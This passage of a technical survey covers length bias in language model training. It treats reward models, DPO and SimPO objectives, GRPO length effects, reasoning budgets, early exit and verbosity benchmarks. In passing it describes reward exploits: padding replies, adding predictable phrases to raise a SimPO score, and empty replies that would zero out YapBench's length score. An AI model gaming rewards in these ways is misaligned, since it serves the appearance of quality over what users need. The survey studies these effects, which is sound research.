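The curve comes from Anthropic's conversations, where answers average fewer than 80 tokens, so it reveals little about bias in page-long answers. The network f also doesn't take the question as input. If people prefer longer answers because the explanations are better, FiMi-RM treats that preference as bias too. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that users sometimes ask for a detailed answer, and they leave open whether true human preference is independent of length.

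### A weight that depends on the question

Bu and colleagues built a reward model that takes the question into account. Their method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), keeps ODIN's two heads but does not discard the length head. A third head reads only the prompt x and sets how much length should count:

r(x, y) = r_Q(x, y) + w(x) · r_L(x, y)

In principle, w(x) can be large for a request to explain something from scratch and close to zero for a question with a short factual answer. The reward model learns w(x) from the same comparisons as everything else, so nobody has to label the questions. The extra head adds less than 1% to the model's running time.

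The following table gives the share of human choices that each reward model predicted correctly. The last two columns split the comparisons by whether people chose the longer or the shorter answer.

| Test | Reward model | All | Longer answer won | Shorter answer won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| | Length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% |
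| | ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% |
| | FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Bu and colleagues, WebGPT | Ordinary | 62.2% | 80.6% | 35.8% |
| | Balanced data | 59.1% | 55.7% | 62.8% |
| | ODIN | 57.9% | 54.9% | 61.0% |
| | ALBM | 63.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% |

Every correction makes the reward model more accurate when people preferred the shorter answer and less accurate when they preferred the longer one. On WebGPT, balanced data and ODIN reduced accuracy to near chance when people preferred the longer answer. ALBM reduced it less and was slightly more accurate overall than the ordinary reward model.

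The language models trained with these rewards followed the same pattern. Replies averaged 261 tokens with the ordinary reward, 228 with ALBM, 206 with ODIN and 125 with balanced data. GPT-4o compared each of the other three models with the one trained on the ordinary reward. ALBM won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, ODIN won 28% and lost 31%, and balanced data, which produced the shortest replies, won 25% and lost 45%.

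Bu and colleagues call the two groups of comparisons "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" questions, but they counted a question as length-sensitive if the longer answer won. A question that needs one word would be in that group if a rater preferred the padded answer. The split therefore can't show that w(x) identifies questions that need long answers.

In a separate analysis, the team used posts from four Reddit communities, on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice, to measure how strongly each reward model relied on length and how strongly human ratings correlated with length. ALBM's reliance followed the human pattern across the four communities more closely than ODIN's did.

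The overall gain also didn't hold in every test. ALBM was more accurate than the ordinary reward model on WebGPT and on Anthropic's conversations, but less accurate on the Stack questions (59.1% against 60.7%) and when the team built it on two other language models. It was more accurate than ODIN and training on balanced data in all of these tests.

### Changing the preference objective

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so the change has to go into its loss or its labels. Park and colleagues derived a version with a length term. They started from the penalised reward r − α|y|, where |y| is the number of tokens in reply y. The ideal trained model π\* for that reward is

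π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^((r(y) − α|y|)/β)

where π_ref is the starting model. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log[π\*(y)/π_ref(y)] + α|y| + a constant for the prompt

The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. With y_w as the preferred reply and y_l as the rejected one, the loss becomes

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] + α|y_w| − α|y_l|)

When the preferred reply is longer, the length term accounts for part of the preference, so the model changes less than it does when the preferred reply is shorter. With α at 0.01 and a difference of 50 tokens, the first training step gives a pair a weight of 0.38 if the longer reply is preferred and 0.62 if the shorter one is. Ordinary DPO gives both pairs a weight of 0.5.

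Park and colleagues found that this kept replies much closer in length to those from the imitation-trained model, with no significant change in win rate at the same β. It also let them use a lower β. The regularised models' replies were then about as long as those from high-β DPO, but their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, were higher by close to 20% in dialogue and 15% in summaries. But the derivation starts from a fixed penalty per token, so the regularised loss has the same weakness as the plain penalty, which is that the same α applies to every prompt, whether it is about the capital of Australia or the parking fine.

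Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, changed how the objective counts tokens. They dropped the starting model from the formula and used the average log probability of a reply's tokens as the reward:

r(y) = (β/|y|) · log π(y)

loss = −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l) − γ)

The margin γ requires the preferred reply to win by a set amount. The sum of log probabilities is divided by length because it always falls as a reply grows. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a 50-token reply has a log probability of −35 and a 100-token reply −69, though the average per token is the same. Without the division, training has to inflate the probability of long text to make a longer preferred reply score higher. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, their models wrote longer and worse replies.

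SimPO limits growth in length but does not reliably shorten replies. On AlpacaEval, it shortened Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies from 1,899 characters to 1,825, about the same length as with DPO. Gemma-2-9B's replies grew from 1,571 characters to 1,833, although its length-adjusted win rate also rose from 51.1% to 72.4%. Averaging log probability over tokens also does not make the reward independent of length. If twenty tokens average −1.0, adding twenty predictable ones at −0.2 raises the average to −0.6. Stock phrases at the end of a reply can therefore raise its reward.

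In the same tests, starting from a Mistral model, Park and colleagues' regularised DPO had a higher length-adjusted win rate than ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval (17.4% against 15.1%), but a lower win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical prompts (8.0% against 10.4%). SimPO reached 21.5% on AlpacaEval and 16.6% on Arena-Hard. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* changed how the likelihood of a reply enters DPO, and cut length by 10% to 40% while improving overall performance.

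More recent work suggests that a length term controls length poorly when training runs for several rounds. In iterative DPO, the model writes new replies after each round, and preference labels on those replies are used to train it in the next round. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) found that neither a length penalty nor regularised DPO shortened replies much in this setting. Its own method, which is meant to stop preferences from becoming more biased during training, shortened them more.

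Zhao and colleagues kept the DPO formula but replaced the preference labels. They used each reward model to rescore 8,000 pairs and label the preferred reply in each. With labels from the ordinary reward model, the trained Qwen model averaged 254 tokens and had a length-adjusted win rate of 58.6%. With labels from FiMi-RM, it averaged 174 tokens and won 62.2%. On this evidence, better labels can help as much as a new objective, at least in a single round on short conversations.

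### What a reward-model test can miss

Papers on many of these methods report success as a lower correlation between score and length on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on such a set can confirm that a correction works, even if the true quality of every answer is known. Their proof keeps the reward model, correction and test set the same and varies only the starting language model. Depending on that model, training can improve quality, improve quality while increasing a different bias, swap one bias for another without improving quality, or overcorrect and make replies worse. The test scores are identical in all four cases because they don't depend on the starting model.

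They also found the gap in practice when they tested a method published by Huang and colleagues in 2025, which estimates how scores vary with length around each answer and subtracts the trend. On AlpacaEval, the method cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers. But among replies to the same prompt, the four newer reward models now tended to score shorter ones higher, and in three of them this bias was larger than the original one. On school maths problems, all five reward models tended to score longer solutions higher after the correction, and in one case the accuracy of the selected solutions fell by 3.6 percentage points.

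Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections for reward bias. Five made true quality worse in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these came from the new tests. One of the two, the internal correction by Fein and colleagues, still helped four of the five reward models. For another 12 corrections, the papers reported better language models but did not check broadly for new biases. For the remaining 13, the papers did not measure the quality of a trained language model. None of the papers measured whether the trained model had become overconfident.

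Sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users or flatter them, is another possible side effect. Among 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute, those that took the person's side were on average 125 characters shorter. Rewarding brevity might therefore also reward agreement, though sycophancy did not increase significantly in the GRPO experiment. Lamparth and colleagues recommend training from at least two different starting models and measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy afterwards.

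### Remove length or condition on the request

ODIN and FiMi-RM aim for scores that have no relationship with length, while ALBM aims for scores in which length counts as much as the question warrants. ALBM's aim is better. If a user asks for the five steps to reset a router, and the candidate replies differ only in how many of those steps they include, the better replies are also the longer ones. A score with no correlation to length could not penalize the missing steps.

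The case for removing length from the reward is strongest when two replies give a user the same information equally clearly. The longer one should not score higher, unless the user asked for a particular length, which makes length part of the task. The pairs that Kim and colleagues built express this rule directly, and it applies to one-word answers as well as page-long ones.

Conditioning on the question is not enough, because ALBM learns its weights from the raters' choices. If raters reward padding in legal answers, w(x) will rise for legal questions and preserve the bias. Training on pairs of answers that match in content but differ in length could correct this by teaching the reward model not to score extra words alone, even on topics where good answers tend to be long. Using both conditioning and matched pairs would remove the reward for padding while keeping the reward for supplying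 missing steps.

The existing results support this only in part. Methods that suppress length everywhere lost accuracy where people preferred the longer answer. ALBM lost less, but its advantage over an ordinary reward model did not hold across datasets. A stronger test would have people sort the questions by how long an answer each one needs before anyone compares replies, then count answers that are too short separately from those that are too long.

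## Stopping hidden reasoning in time

Reasoning models write out their working before the answer the user sees. A special marker ends this hidden reasoning, and the end-of-turn token later ends the answer, so a model can stop too early or too late at either point. To train such models on mathematics, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic check that gives 1 point for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The check doesn't reward length, yet outputs still get longer during training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model whose output grew steadily during training.

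Training can lengthen a model's hidden reasoning in two ways. Longer reasoning can produce more right answers, so rewarding right answers encourages it. The formula that turns rewards into changes to the model can also favour length by accident.

### When more reasoning helps

One way to test whether more reasoning helps is to block the end-of-thinking marker so the model keeps reasoning. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) cites an experiment in which this raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, taken from a US mathematics competition for strong school students, so the gain is about two problems.

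Whether extra text helps depends on what it contains. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compared pairs of solutions that followed the same plan but differed in length. For models trained to reason, length made almost no difference to accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Steps that checked an earlier result were more common in successful solutions, but restating or elaborating on a point never distinguished successful solutions from failed ones.

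Checking can also go on too long. In an example from *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026), a model found the right answer, 116, to an AIME problem and then verified it seven more times. A reward for correctness alone gives the same score with or without those seven checks, so it doesn't train the model to skip them.

### How GRPO favours long failures

The accidental cause is easiest to see in GRPO, the algorithm that compares a group of answers to the same question. Each answer i gets an advantage based on its reward R:

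A_i = (R_i − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

If half the answers are right and half are wrong, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Right answers then have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. GRPO averages over the tokens within each answer, so every token gets a weight of A_i divided by the answer's length:

| | 100-token answer | 1,000-token answer |
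|---|---|---|
| Right (advantage +1) | +0.01 per token | +0.001 per token |
| Wrong (advantage −1) | −0.01 per token | −0.001 per token |

A negative weight makes each token it applies to, including the end-of-turn token, less probable at that point in the text. Training therefore discourages ending a wrong answer after 100 tokens ten times as strongly as ending one after 1,000, which favours longer wrong answers. Among right answers, it encourages shorter ones more strongly.

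According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the effect pushes average length down when the model's accuracy is high and up when it is low. The paper describes the effect as fairly small in GRPO, because right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update, and finds it stronger in a related algorithm, GSPO. Liu and colleagues found that it mattered in GRPO too.

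### Removing the division

Liu and colleagues proposed a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation and, in practice, divides by a constant, such as the maximum output length, instead of the answer's length. With a maximum of 1,000 tokens and the same half-right group, every token in a wrong answer gets −0.5/1,000 = −0.0005, however long the answer is.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes a different distortion by giving extra weight to questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. If one answer in eight is right, the standard deviation is 0.33, compared with 0.5 when half are right, so the question gets about half again as much weight.

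The team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, on competition mathematics with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. At first, outputs grew along with the reward under both algorithms, so the division cannot explain all of the growth. GRPO's outputs kept growing after the reward began to level off, while Dr. GRPO's did not. On five mathematics tests, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy held up. Dr. GRPO also limited the growth in tests on a version of Llama-3.2-3B.

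Wrong answers can be longer than right ones even if the formula is unbiased, because models write more on problems they find difficult and also get more of those problems wrong. Comparing two algorithms on the same questions controls for difficulty, which makes Liu and colleagues' experiment fairly convincing, at least for small models. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also found that wrong answers were longer than right ones in Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained with GRPO's averaging.

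The error also appeared in code for PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO. Liu and colleagues examined five popular open-source implementations, and all five divided by answer length, although PPO's formula doesn't. But removing the division makes training updates noisier, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out.

### Penalties for overlong outputs

Developers set a maximum length during training, and software cuts off any output that reaches it. The usual practice is to score a cut-off output as a failure, even if its reasoning was sound up to that point. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduces the penalty gradually instead. It gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, then adds a length term that depends on the number of tokens L:

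| Length of output | Length term |
|---|---|
| Up to 16,384 tokens | 0 |
| 16,384 to 20,480 tokens | (16,384 − L) / 4,096 |
| Over 20,480 tokens | −1 |

A correct answer of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the penalty zone and scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. DAPO also averages over all the tokens in a group of answers instead of within each answer, so a token in a long wrong answer counts as much as one in a short wrong answer.

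The team started from Qwen2.5-32B and added its changes one at a time. Standard GRPO reached 30% on AIME 2024. Excluding cut-off outputs from training raised this to 36%, and a change unrelated to length raised it to 38%. The gradual penalty then brought the score to 41%, and giving every token equal weight brought it to 42%. The final change, which skips questions that the model always or never solves, raised it to 50%. Each gain may depend on the changes before it. The penalty starts only at 16,384 tokens, so it doesn't discourage a model from using 5,000 tokens on a problem that needs 200.

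### Rewarding the shorter right answer

Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, compared the lengths of several answers to the same question. For an answer of length L_i in a group whose shortest and longest answers have lengths L_min and L_max, they computed

λ_i = 0.5 − (L_i − L_min) / (L_max − L_min)

A correct answer gets λ_i as an extra reward, and a wrong one gets λ_i only if λ_i is negative. Suppose the answers are 500, 1,000 and 1,500 tokens long. If all three are correct, they get +0.5, 0 and −0.5. A wrong answer of 500 tokens gets nothing extra, so the model cannot earn a bonus by stopping early with a wrong answer, and a wrong answer of 1,500 tokens loses 0.5. The team multiplied this term by a weight and added it to the reward for correctness. The penalty slowed early training, so they trained without it at first and then switched it on.

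The Kimi k1.5 report also tests other ways to shorten reasoning, such as fine-tuning on the shortest correct answer out of several, or using it as the preferred answer in direct preference optimisation. Accuracy fell much more on the harder test, AIME, than on MATH-500. The long-reasoning version of Kimi k1.5 scored 96.2% on MATH-500 and 77.5% on AIME, while the best short-reasoning results were 94.6% and 60.8%.

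*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a simpler reward that gives 1 − γL for a right answer of length L and 0 for a wrong one, where γ is a small number. In GRPO, the pressure to shorten can be strong even when γ is small. When every answer in a group is right, the rewards differ only because of length, and GRPO divides those differences by the rewards' standard deviation, which makes them the same size whatever the value of γ. The pressure therefore stays strong on easy questions until some of the answers become wrong.

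Length penalties can also backfire. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a reward that subtracted L/L_max for right and wrong answers alike, where L is the response's length and L_max is the maximum length. At first, reasoning became shorter and accuracy didn't suffer. With more training, the average length rose again, mainly because wrong answers got longer. The team suspects that the constant pressure to be short damaged the model's ability to complete a solution. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026), explicit length penalties led to outputs that were cut off and wrong.

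Penalizing length only in right answers can make training more stable, according to earlier work cited in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026). *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) instead adjusts the penalty to the difficulty of the problem. For outputs near the maximum length, it multiplies the penalty on right answers by the share of attempts that succeed. If the model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, a long right answer gets an eighth of the usual penalty. Wrong answers always get the full penalty.

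### Training to a stated budget

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a token budget n in the prompt and trained the model to meet it. Each training question came with an instruction to think for n tokens, with n chosen at random between 100 and 4,000. For an output of L tokens, the reward was

r = correct − 0.0003 × |n − L|

where "correct" is 1 or 0. A right answer that misses the budget by 1,000 tokens scores 0.7, whether it is too long or too short. This version can therefore push the model to fill out the reasoning on an easy problem. A second version treats the budget as a maximum:

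r = correct × clip(0.0003 × (n − L) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function keeps the value between 0 and 1. A right answer scores 0.5 at the budget, 0.8 if it is 1,000 tokens under and 0.2 if it is 1,000 over. Wrong answers score 0 at any length.

Aggarwal and Welleck trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and tested it with budgets of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens. With the two smallest budgets, it was 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than the same starting model whose reasoning was cut off or extended by external software. Each doubling of the reasoning length raised accuracy by a roughly similar number of points.

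On mathematics, the average length was within about 3% of the budget. Individual answers varied more, with a root-mean-square error of 18%, and on subjects outside the training data the average was off by 20% to 40%. The version that aims for an exact length was about 1 point less accurate than a comparable model trained without budgets, mostly because it scored lower on AIME. The maximum-length version was as accurate as that model.

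*HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes the same rewards in a model from the Korean company NAVER, with budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. Budgets help control cost, but somebody has to choose the number, and users usually don't know how much reasoning a question needs.

### Early exit

Early exit leaves the model unchanged and stops its reasoning once the answer appears settled. In a common version, software interrupts the reasoning at regular intervals, adds a phrase such as "Final Answer:" and records the model's answer. If the model gives the same answer several times in a row, the software stops the reasoning and returns that answer.

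Mo and colleagues found that agreement between probes is a poor sign that the reasoning is finished. They saved complete reasoning from several models on competition mathematics, then worked out where different rules would have stopped it. On MATH-500, three probes gave matching answers in 1,477 of one 7-billion-parameter model's 1,500 runs. The answer at that point was right 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% when the model finished reasoning. On one problem, the model gave the wrong answer, 37, on ten probes in a row and later reached the correct answer, 46.

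The reason seems to be that a probe forces the model to give an answer before it has one. In the first tenth of the reasoning, two differently worded probes at the same point produced different answers 54% of the time, compared with 16% near the end.

Requiring more probes to agree makes early exit safer but saves fewer tokens. With 12 matching probes, the rule saved 32% of tokens, but about one stop in nine returned an answer that the model later abandoned. Of those 216 stops, 155 prevented a correction and 16 kept a right answer that the model would have changed to a wrong one. In the other 45, the early and final answers were both wrong. With 24 matching probes, 7% of stops were still premature and the token saving fell to 13%. Mo and colleagues tried 3,520 rules, and none met any of their preset standards for combining savings with accuracy.

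Other signals work better. DEER, a method from 2025, waits for a natural break in the reasoning and stops if the model gives a trial answer with high confidence. In the team's tests, cutting reasoning by 28% with DEER lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, compared with 6.0 for the best agreement rule. At a 33% cut, the losses were 2.0 and 8.3 points. PUMA, a 2026 method that the team also describes, considers agreement only after the reasoning has become repetitive. It removed about a quarter of the tokens while maintaining accuracy. But *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) found that a model can also settle on a wrong answer very early, so even a reliable signal that the answer is stable doesn't mean it is right.

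Stopping rules also transfer poorly between tasks. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026), rules tuned on one task and applied to another caused more errors than their target allowed in 18 of 44 cases. Tuning them again on the new task fixed this. In the same paper, a learned rule for Qwen3 saved 10 to 17 percentage points more tokens on mathematics than a fixed budget did, with accuracy 2.4 to 2.9 points below full reasoning.

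### How much accuracy is lost

A hard token limit reduces accuracy far more than training a model to be brief. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters averaged 62.4% on mathematics tests with a limit of 8,000 tokens. With a limit of 2,048, its accuracy fell to 31.9%, and 93% of its outputs ended at the limit. Versions trained to use about 2,000 tokens stayed within 1.4 points of the original score.

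When the reasoning and the visible answer share one limit, long reasoning can leave no room for the answer. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested a limit of 512 tokens on school mathematics problems. Accuracy was 99.0% when the model finished and 31.8% when the limit cut it off. That gap overstates the effect of the cutoff, because the model tends to finish easier problems sooner. At 128 tokens, though, nearly all the cut-off outputs had no answer.

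The loss falls mostly on hard questions. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) cut reasoning at 1,500 tokens and used a separate step to choose an answer from what was there. These are its average results for seven reasoning models on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge:

| Official difficulty | Full reasoning | Cut at 1,500 tokens | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 69.1% | 69.2% | +0.1 |
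| Middle | 67.7% | 66.9% | −0.8 |
| Hard | 61.0% | 56.1% | −4.9 |

The breakdown by difficulty was exploratory and included only 167 hard questions, almost all in science or engineering. The paper also reports results with a separate limit tuned for each test. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, this cut the cost by 80%, and accuracy was 87.1%, against 86.1% with full reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it cut the cost by only 39%, and accuracy fell from 88.3% to 87.5%.

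*On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) found a similar pattern in several models, including Qwen3.8 27B. Accuracy fell as reasoning got shorter, and it usually fell most on tasks that normally needed long reasoning.

These results seem to conflict with those of He and colleagues, who found that reasoning length had little effect on the hardest questions, because the two studies define "hard" differently. He and colleagues sorted questions by how often Qwen3 solved them, and their hardest group contained those it solved at most 25% of the time. Length made little difference there because the model usually failed anyway. It also made little difference on questions the model solved more than 75% of the time. On the questions in between, accuracy was highest when reasoning was close to the average length of the model's right answers, and fell when it was much shorter or longer.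 The hard SuperGPQA questions, with an average accuracy of 61%, probably include many in this middle range.

Giving the most tokens to the hardest questions can therefore waste them. He and colleagues' own method, CARE, estimates for each question whether more or less reasoning would help. During training, it sorts the sampled answers by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter half with that of the longer half:

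r = correct + d × L/L_max

Here d is −1 if the shorter half is more accurate, +1 if the longer half is, and 0 if they are equal. If two of the four shorter answers to a question are right and three of the four longer ones are, the model gets a bonus for length on that question. On Qwen3-4B, the method reduced token use by up to 37% compared with the original model. Its largest gain in accuracy over GRPO was 4 points, on a 2026 mathematics competition. *Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) also treats questions differently by difficulty. It shortened reasoning on easy problems without reducing accuracy, and lengthened reasoning on hard ones, which improved accuracy.

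### Short reasoning and short answers

Short reasoning and a short visible answer are separate properties. A model can reason for 5,000 tokens and then answer "116", or skip the reasoning and write three pages.

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran five Qwen3 models on 541 prompts with reasoning switched on and off, and found that reasoning made little difference to the length of a typical visible answer. The median answer was 153 to 179 words without reasoning, and switching reasoning on changed the median by between −9 and +16 words. The average rose by 11 to 67 words because a few answers became much longer. The experiment involved no further training of the models.

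Training can link the length of the reasoning to the length of the visible answer. The reward in Aggarwal and Welleck measures length over the whole output, and the ratio of reasoning to visible solution stayed fairly stable across budgets. With small budgets, the visible part was often just the final answer. With the two largest, the visible part stopped growing while the reasoning kept getting longer.

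Training on longer reasoning can also change the answers users see. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that adding long reasoning examples to the training data for Mistral's chat models improved scores in science and mathematics, but also led to excessive reflection, internal monologue and backtracking in the answers. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026), models trained to follow written principles through hidden reasoning gave visible answers twice as long on average as those from a version that relied on prompting, though one Qwen model accounted for most of the increase. Some of the added length was useful, because the trained models more often explained a refusal and offered alternatives. A stronger length penalty during training could shorten the answers.

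None of these experiments penalised only the reasoning and then measured the length of everyday answers, so the evidence on how such a penalty affects those answers is indirect. A penalty on the whole output rewards removing a needed explanation from the visible answer as much as removing a redundant check from the reasoning. A developer who wants to shorten the reasoning without losing needed explanations has to count the tokens before and after the end-of-thinking marker separately.

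## Measuring whether an answer is too long

A word count alone cannot show that an answer is too long. A forty-word answer is too long when the question is what the capital of Australia is, but too short when it is how to appeal against a parking fine. A test therefore needs a standard for how long the answer to each question should be. One option is to write the shortest adequate answer to every question and measure how much longer the model's answer is. Another common approach is to compare two models' answers and adjust the result for the difference in length, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't establish how long either answer should have been.

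### The minimal sufficient answer

In January 2026, Borisov and colleagues published YapBench, a benchmark of 304 English prompts that need only a short reply. For each prompt, they wrote a minimal sufficient answer that was correct, clear and enough for a typical user, cutting it until removing anything more would make it wrong or unclear. If reviewers kept disagreeing about what was enough, the team rewrote or dropped the prompt.

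| Category | Prompts | Example | Minimal sufficient answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear or nearly empty message | 60 | :):):) | Could you clarify your question? |
| Short factual question | 126 | Who wrote 1984? | George Orwell |
| One line of code or one command | 118 | Count lines in file.txt using wc | wc -l file.txt |

A reply's YapScore is the number of characters it has beyond the minimal sufficient answer:

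YapScore = max(0, L − B)

Here L is the length of the reply and B is the length of the minimal sufficient answer. If that answer is "George Orwell", B is 13 characters, counting the space. The reply "George Orwell wrote 1984, which appeared in 1949." has 49 characters, so it scores 49 − 13 = 36. The reply "Orwell" scores 0 because the formula counts no excess for replies shorter than B.

Borisov and colleagues take the median score in each category because a few very long replies could dominate an average. A model's YapIndex is the plain average of its three medians. GPT-3.5 Turbo's medians were 18 characters for unclear messages, 36 for factual questions and 14 for code, so its YapIndex was (18 + 36 + 14)/3 = 22.7. The 36-character surplus on a typical factual question is about the same as in the sentence about Orwell.

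Writing the minimal answers takes some judgement. The paper's examples give the freezing point of water in Celsius as "0°C" in one place and "0" in another. That two-character difference hardly matters when many models overshoot by hundreds of characters. Choosing a minimal answer is harder when the shortest correct one may puzzle the reader. When asked for the world's largest desert, Gemini 3 Pro named Antarctica and explained that low precipitation defines a desert. Only some readers need that explanation to believe the answer, but YapBench has one standard for all of them.

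### How far models overshoot

The team tested 62 models and ran 14 of them again in reasoning mode, for 76 results. They sent each prompt on its own through a developer interface, with no system prompt (standing instructions from a developer), and did not count hidden reasoning. A consumer app built on the same model may behave differently, because its developer can use the system prompt to ask for shorter or longer replies.

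These are some of the results, in surplus characters:

| Model | Unclear messages | Factual questions | One-line code | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 27 | 263 | 4 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78.5 | 63 | 616 | 252.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 | 539.8 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427.0 |

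The highest index, GLM-4.5's, was about 63 times the lowest. Half of the results were above 274 characters, or roughly 45 surplus words.

Excess length varies widely between categories, which the index doesn't show. GPT-5 had the lowest excess of any model on factual questions but wrote more than 270 surplus characters in reply to unclear messages. Grok 4.1 Fast showed the opposite pattern. The excess on unclear messages often comes from guessing what the user meant. Given only "42", Gemini 3 Flash wrote about Douglas Adams, molybdenum, rainbows, baseball and Spider-Man. On code, models tend to add headings, explanations and alternative versions around a single command.

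Reasoning mode usually made little difference to the index, changing it by fewer than 16 characters in ten of the 14 pairs. This fits Senthil Kumar's finding that the typical visible answer stays about the same length. Among the other four pairs, DeepSeek V3.2's index fell from 426 to 215, while Qwen Plus's rose from 267 to 800.

Newer models scored slightly worse. Among the 57 with a known release date, the correlation between date and YapIndex was 0.21, so the date accounts for about 4% of the variation. If there were no trend, chance would produce a correlation at least that large more than one time in ten. Scores varied widely within a single company, with OpenAI's models alone ranging from 23 to 270. The published results end with models from December 2025, and the team maintains a live leaderboard for later ones.

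### Answers that are too short

GPT-3.5 Turbo, which ranked first, dates from 2023 and is much less capable than most of the models below it. Borisov and colleagues conclude that more capable models don't have to give longer replies, which seems right. But the ranking doesn't show that GPT-3.5 Turbo usually stops in the right place, because no prompt in YapBench needs a long answer. A model that also gave a one-line answer in the parking fine example would keep its rank. The team plans to add control prompts that call for detail.

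YapBench also doesn't check whether answers are correct. "Aldous Huxley" and "George Orwell" both have 13 characters, so both get a perfect score as answers to "Who wrote 1984?" This is a minor problem when comparing existing models, because Borisov and colleagues chose questions so easy that almost any model should get them right. It would be a serious problem if a developer used the score as a training reward, because a model could reach an index of zero by giving empty replies.

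The same weakness appears when scoring real answers. In an example from *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026), a user asks Mistral-7B to explain the base rate fallacy and list five ways politicians use it. The model's ordinary answer is 618 tokens long. A method for shortening answers cuts it to 390 tokens, but the text breaks off in the middle of the third example. With added safeguards, the method produces a 421-token answer with all five examples and a closing sentence. A score based on length alone would rank the incomplete 390-token answer first.

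A measure of length can account for correctness by dividing a model's average number of tokens by its accuracy, which gives the tokens used per correct answer. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) applies this measure to small models that answer questions about images. Models trained on data selected for concise answers used 47 to 64 tokens per correct answer, and the most verbose model in the comparison used about 40 times as many.

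The ratio can still rank a worse model higher. A model that averages 10 tokens and is right 20% of the time uses 50 tokens per correct answer. One that averages 60 tokens and is right 90% of the time uses 67, so it looks less efficient, though most users would much rather have it.

A tester can avoid this by first counting the answers that are wrong or leave out something the user asked for, and then measuring excess length only among the rest. In the Mistral example, the 390-token reply would count as incomplete, and the tester would compare only the 421-token and 618-token replies on length.

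### Length-controlled win rates

Most questions don't have a minimal sufficient answer that everyone would accept, so benchmarks for open-ended requests tend to compare answers. A judge that favours length then rewards padding. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the correction used for AlpacaEval's length-adjusted win rates. For each of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better than a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

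Dubois and colleagues fit a regression that splits each preference into three parts:

P(model preferred) = σ(a + φ · tanh(d/s) + c)

The term a is the model's general strength relative to the baseline, and c reflects how the model does on that instruction. In the middle term, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is how strongly the preference for this model varies with length. The tanh function levels off, rising only from 0.76 at a difference of one standard deviation to 0.96 at two, so very long answers gain little over long ones.

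After fitting the formula, the team sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate to estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Suppose a is −0.4, φ is 0.8 and c is 0, and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The sum is −0.4 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.21, which gives a win rate of 55%. With the length term at zero, the sum is −0.4 and the win rate is 40%.

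Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models either to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information, or to give as much detail as possible. An unbiased score should differ little between the two versions if their content is equally good.

| Model | Raw win rate: detailed / standard / concise | Length-controlled: detailed / standard / concise |
|---|---|---|
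| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.3% / 50.0% / 22.9% | 51.6% / 50.0% / 41.9% |
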